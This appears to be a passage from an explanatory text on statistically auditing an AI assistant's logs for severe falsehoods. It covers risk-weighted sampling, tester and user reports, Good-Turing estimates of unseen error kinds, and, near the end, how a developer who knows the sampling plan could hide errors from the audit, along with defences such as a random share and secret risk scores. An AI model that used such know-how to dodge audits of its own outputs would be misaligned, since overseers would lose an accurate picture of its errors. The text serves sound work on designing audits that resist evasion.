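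Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first the workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers solved this by giving each of the two kinds of mistake its own task. An auditor could similarly pay only for severe falsehoods, and pay most for those on queries with low risk scores. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* guides workers further by showing them simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions.

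As with other prompts written by testers, the success rate can't go into the estimate. More than a quarter of the workers' submissions fooled the classifier, for example, but hate speech made up less than 0.1% of web pages. What testers find can still define a new risk group for the next sample. If a tester discovers the mistakes about combining medicines, the auditor could check a random 200 of the 2,000 logged queries on that subject for about $17,000 and would find 30 severe falsehoods on average. The largest gap in the audit would then become one of its best-measured parts, because each falsehood found would represent only ten in the log.

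User reports can help in the same way, but only with errors that users eventually notice. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit card fraud, which customers usually report, with hate speech that gets past a filter and may never be discovered.

Even a few user reports can reveal a bad risk score. Suppose users flagged 400 of the low-risk conversations, including 12 of the 300 with hidden errors. The auditor could check all 400 for about $34,000. Finding 12 severe falsehoods wouldn't change the population rate much, and the auditor couldn't scale them up without knowing how often users report such mistakes. But the auditor would typically estimate from the audit sample that the low-risk group contains none, so finding 12 would be strong evidence that the score was missing severe errors.

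### Estimating how many kinds of error remain unseen

The auditor can also use the errors already found to estimate how much the audit has missed. The Good-Turing method does this by counting the kinds of error that have turned up exactly once. If there are many, more kinds probably remain to be found, but if new finds are mostly of kinds already seen, few others are likely to remain.

Suppose the typical audit's 12 severe falsehoods include five wrong doses for children, three mistakes about allergies and four that are each the only one of their kind. Then about a third of any further finds from the same design should be of a new kind. To describe ordinary use instead, the auditor has to add up the importance weights of those four:

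$$\hat u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\substack{\text{finds that are the}\\ \text{only one of their kind}}} w_i$$

If three of the four came from the high-risk group and one from the medium, they represent about 132 severe falsehoods in the log. The estimated rate for unseen kinds is then 0.013%, about half the audit's reported total.

This estimate is right on average, but it has the same weakness as the audit. The mistakes about combining medicines count toward it only if the sample includes one, and more than half of audits find nothing in the low-risk group. The estimate also depends on how finely the labeller divides the errors. If every drug counted as a separate kind, nearly every error found would be the only one of its kind.

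Roitblat (2021), in *FOMO*, asks the related question of whether, when a search in a lawsuit finds 80% of the relevant documents, the other 20% contain anything new. He models this partly as a coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to see every kind of item. If the missing documents are similar to the others, they will mostly repeat topics already found. But a search with the same recall can miss every document on one topic.

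### When the developer knows the plan

The errors discussed so far were hidden by accident. But a developer who knows how the auditor will sample might fix only the errors the audit is likely to find, much as YouTube's uploaders can adapt to its classifier.

If a developer removed all 290 severe falsehoods from the high- and medium-risk groups but left the 310 in the low-risk group, the population rate would fall from 0.06% to 0.031%. But 98% of audits with the 90/9/1 split would find no severe falsehoods and report a rate of zero, as would 54% with the square-root split and 21% with random sampling. Reporting the upper limit as well would make this less misleading, since the limit for the 90/9/1 split is almost 5% even when an audit finds nothing.

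The auditor can work out how bad this could get. If the remaining severe falsehoods make up a share m of use, and they all lie among queries with an importance weight of w, the expected number of finds is

$$\frac{nm}{w}$$

A developer trying to avoid detection would therefore leave the errors where the weight w is largest. The auditor's best defence is to make the largest weight as small as possible. Its minimum is 1, which random sampling achieves. If the developer knows the plan and can choose freely which errors to leave, no targeted design guarantees more finds than a random sample of the same size.

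Real developers have less control than that, because they don't know where all the errors are and can't always fix one kind without affecting others. A mixture is therefore a reasonable compromise. If the auditor keeps half of the 5,000 draws random, the expected number of finds is at least half what fully random sampling would give, wherever the errors are. For the 310 remaining falsehoods, the average would be at least about 0.8 finds, compared with 1.55 for a fully random sample.

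The auditor can also make the targeted draws harder to predict by keeping the risk scores secret and changing them between audits. Choosing the sample only after the log is complete, and judging the answers that users received, helps because the developer can no longer improve those answers. The developer could still leave conversations out of the log, so the auditor should compare the log's size with an independent count of queries, such as billing records. The size of the random share doesn't need to be secret, because it doesn't reveal which answers to fix.
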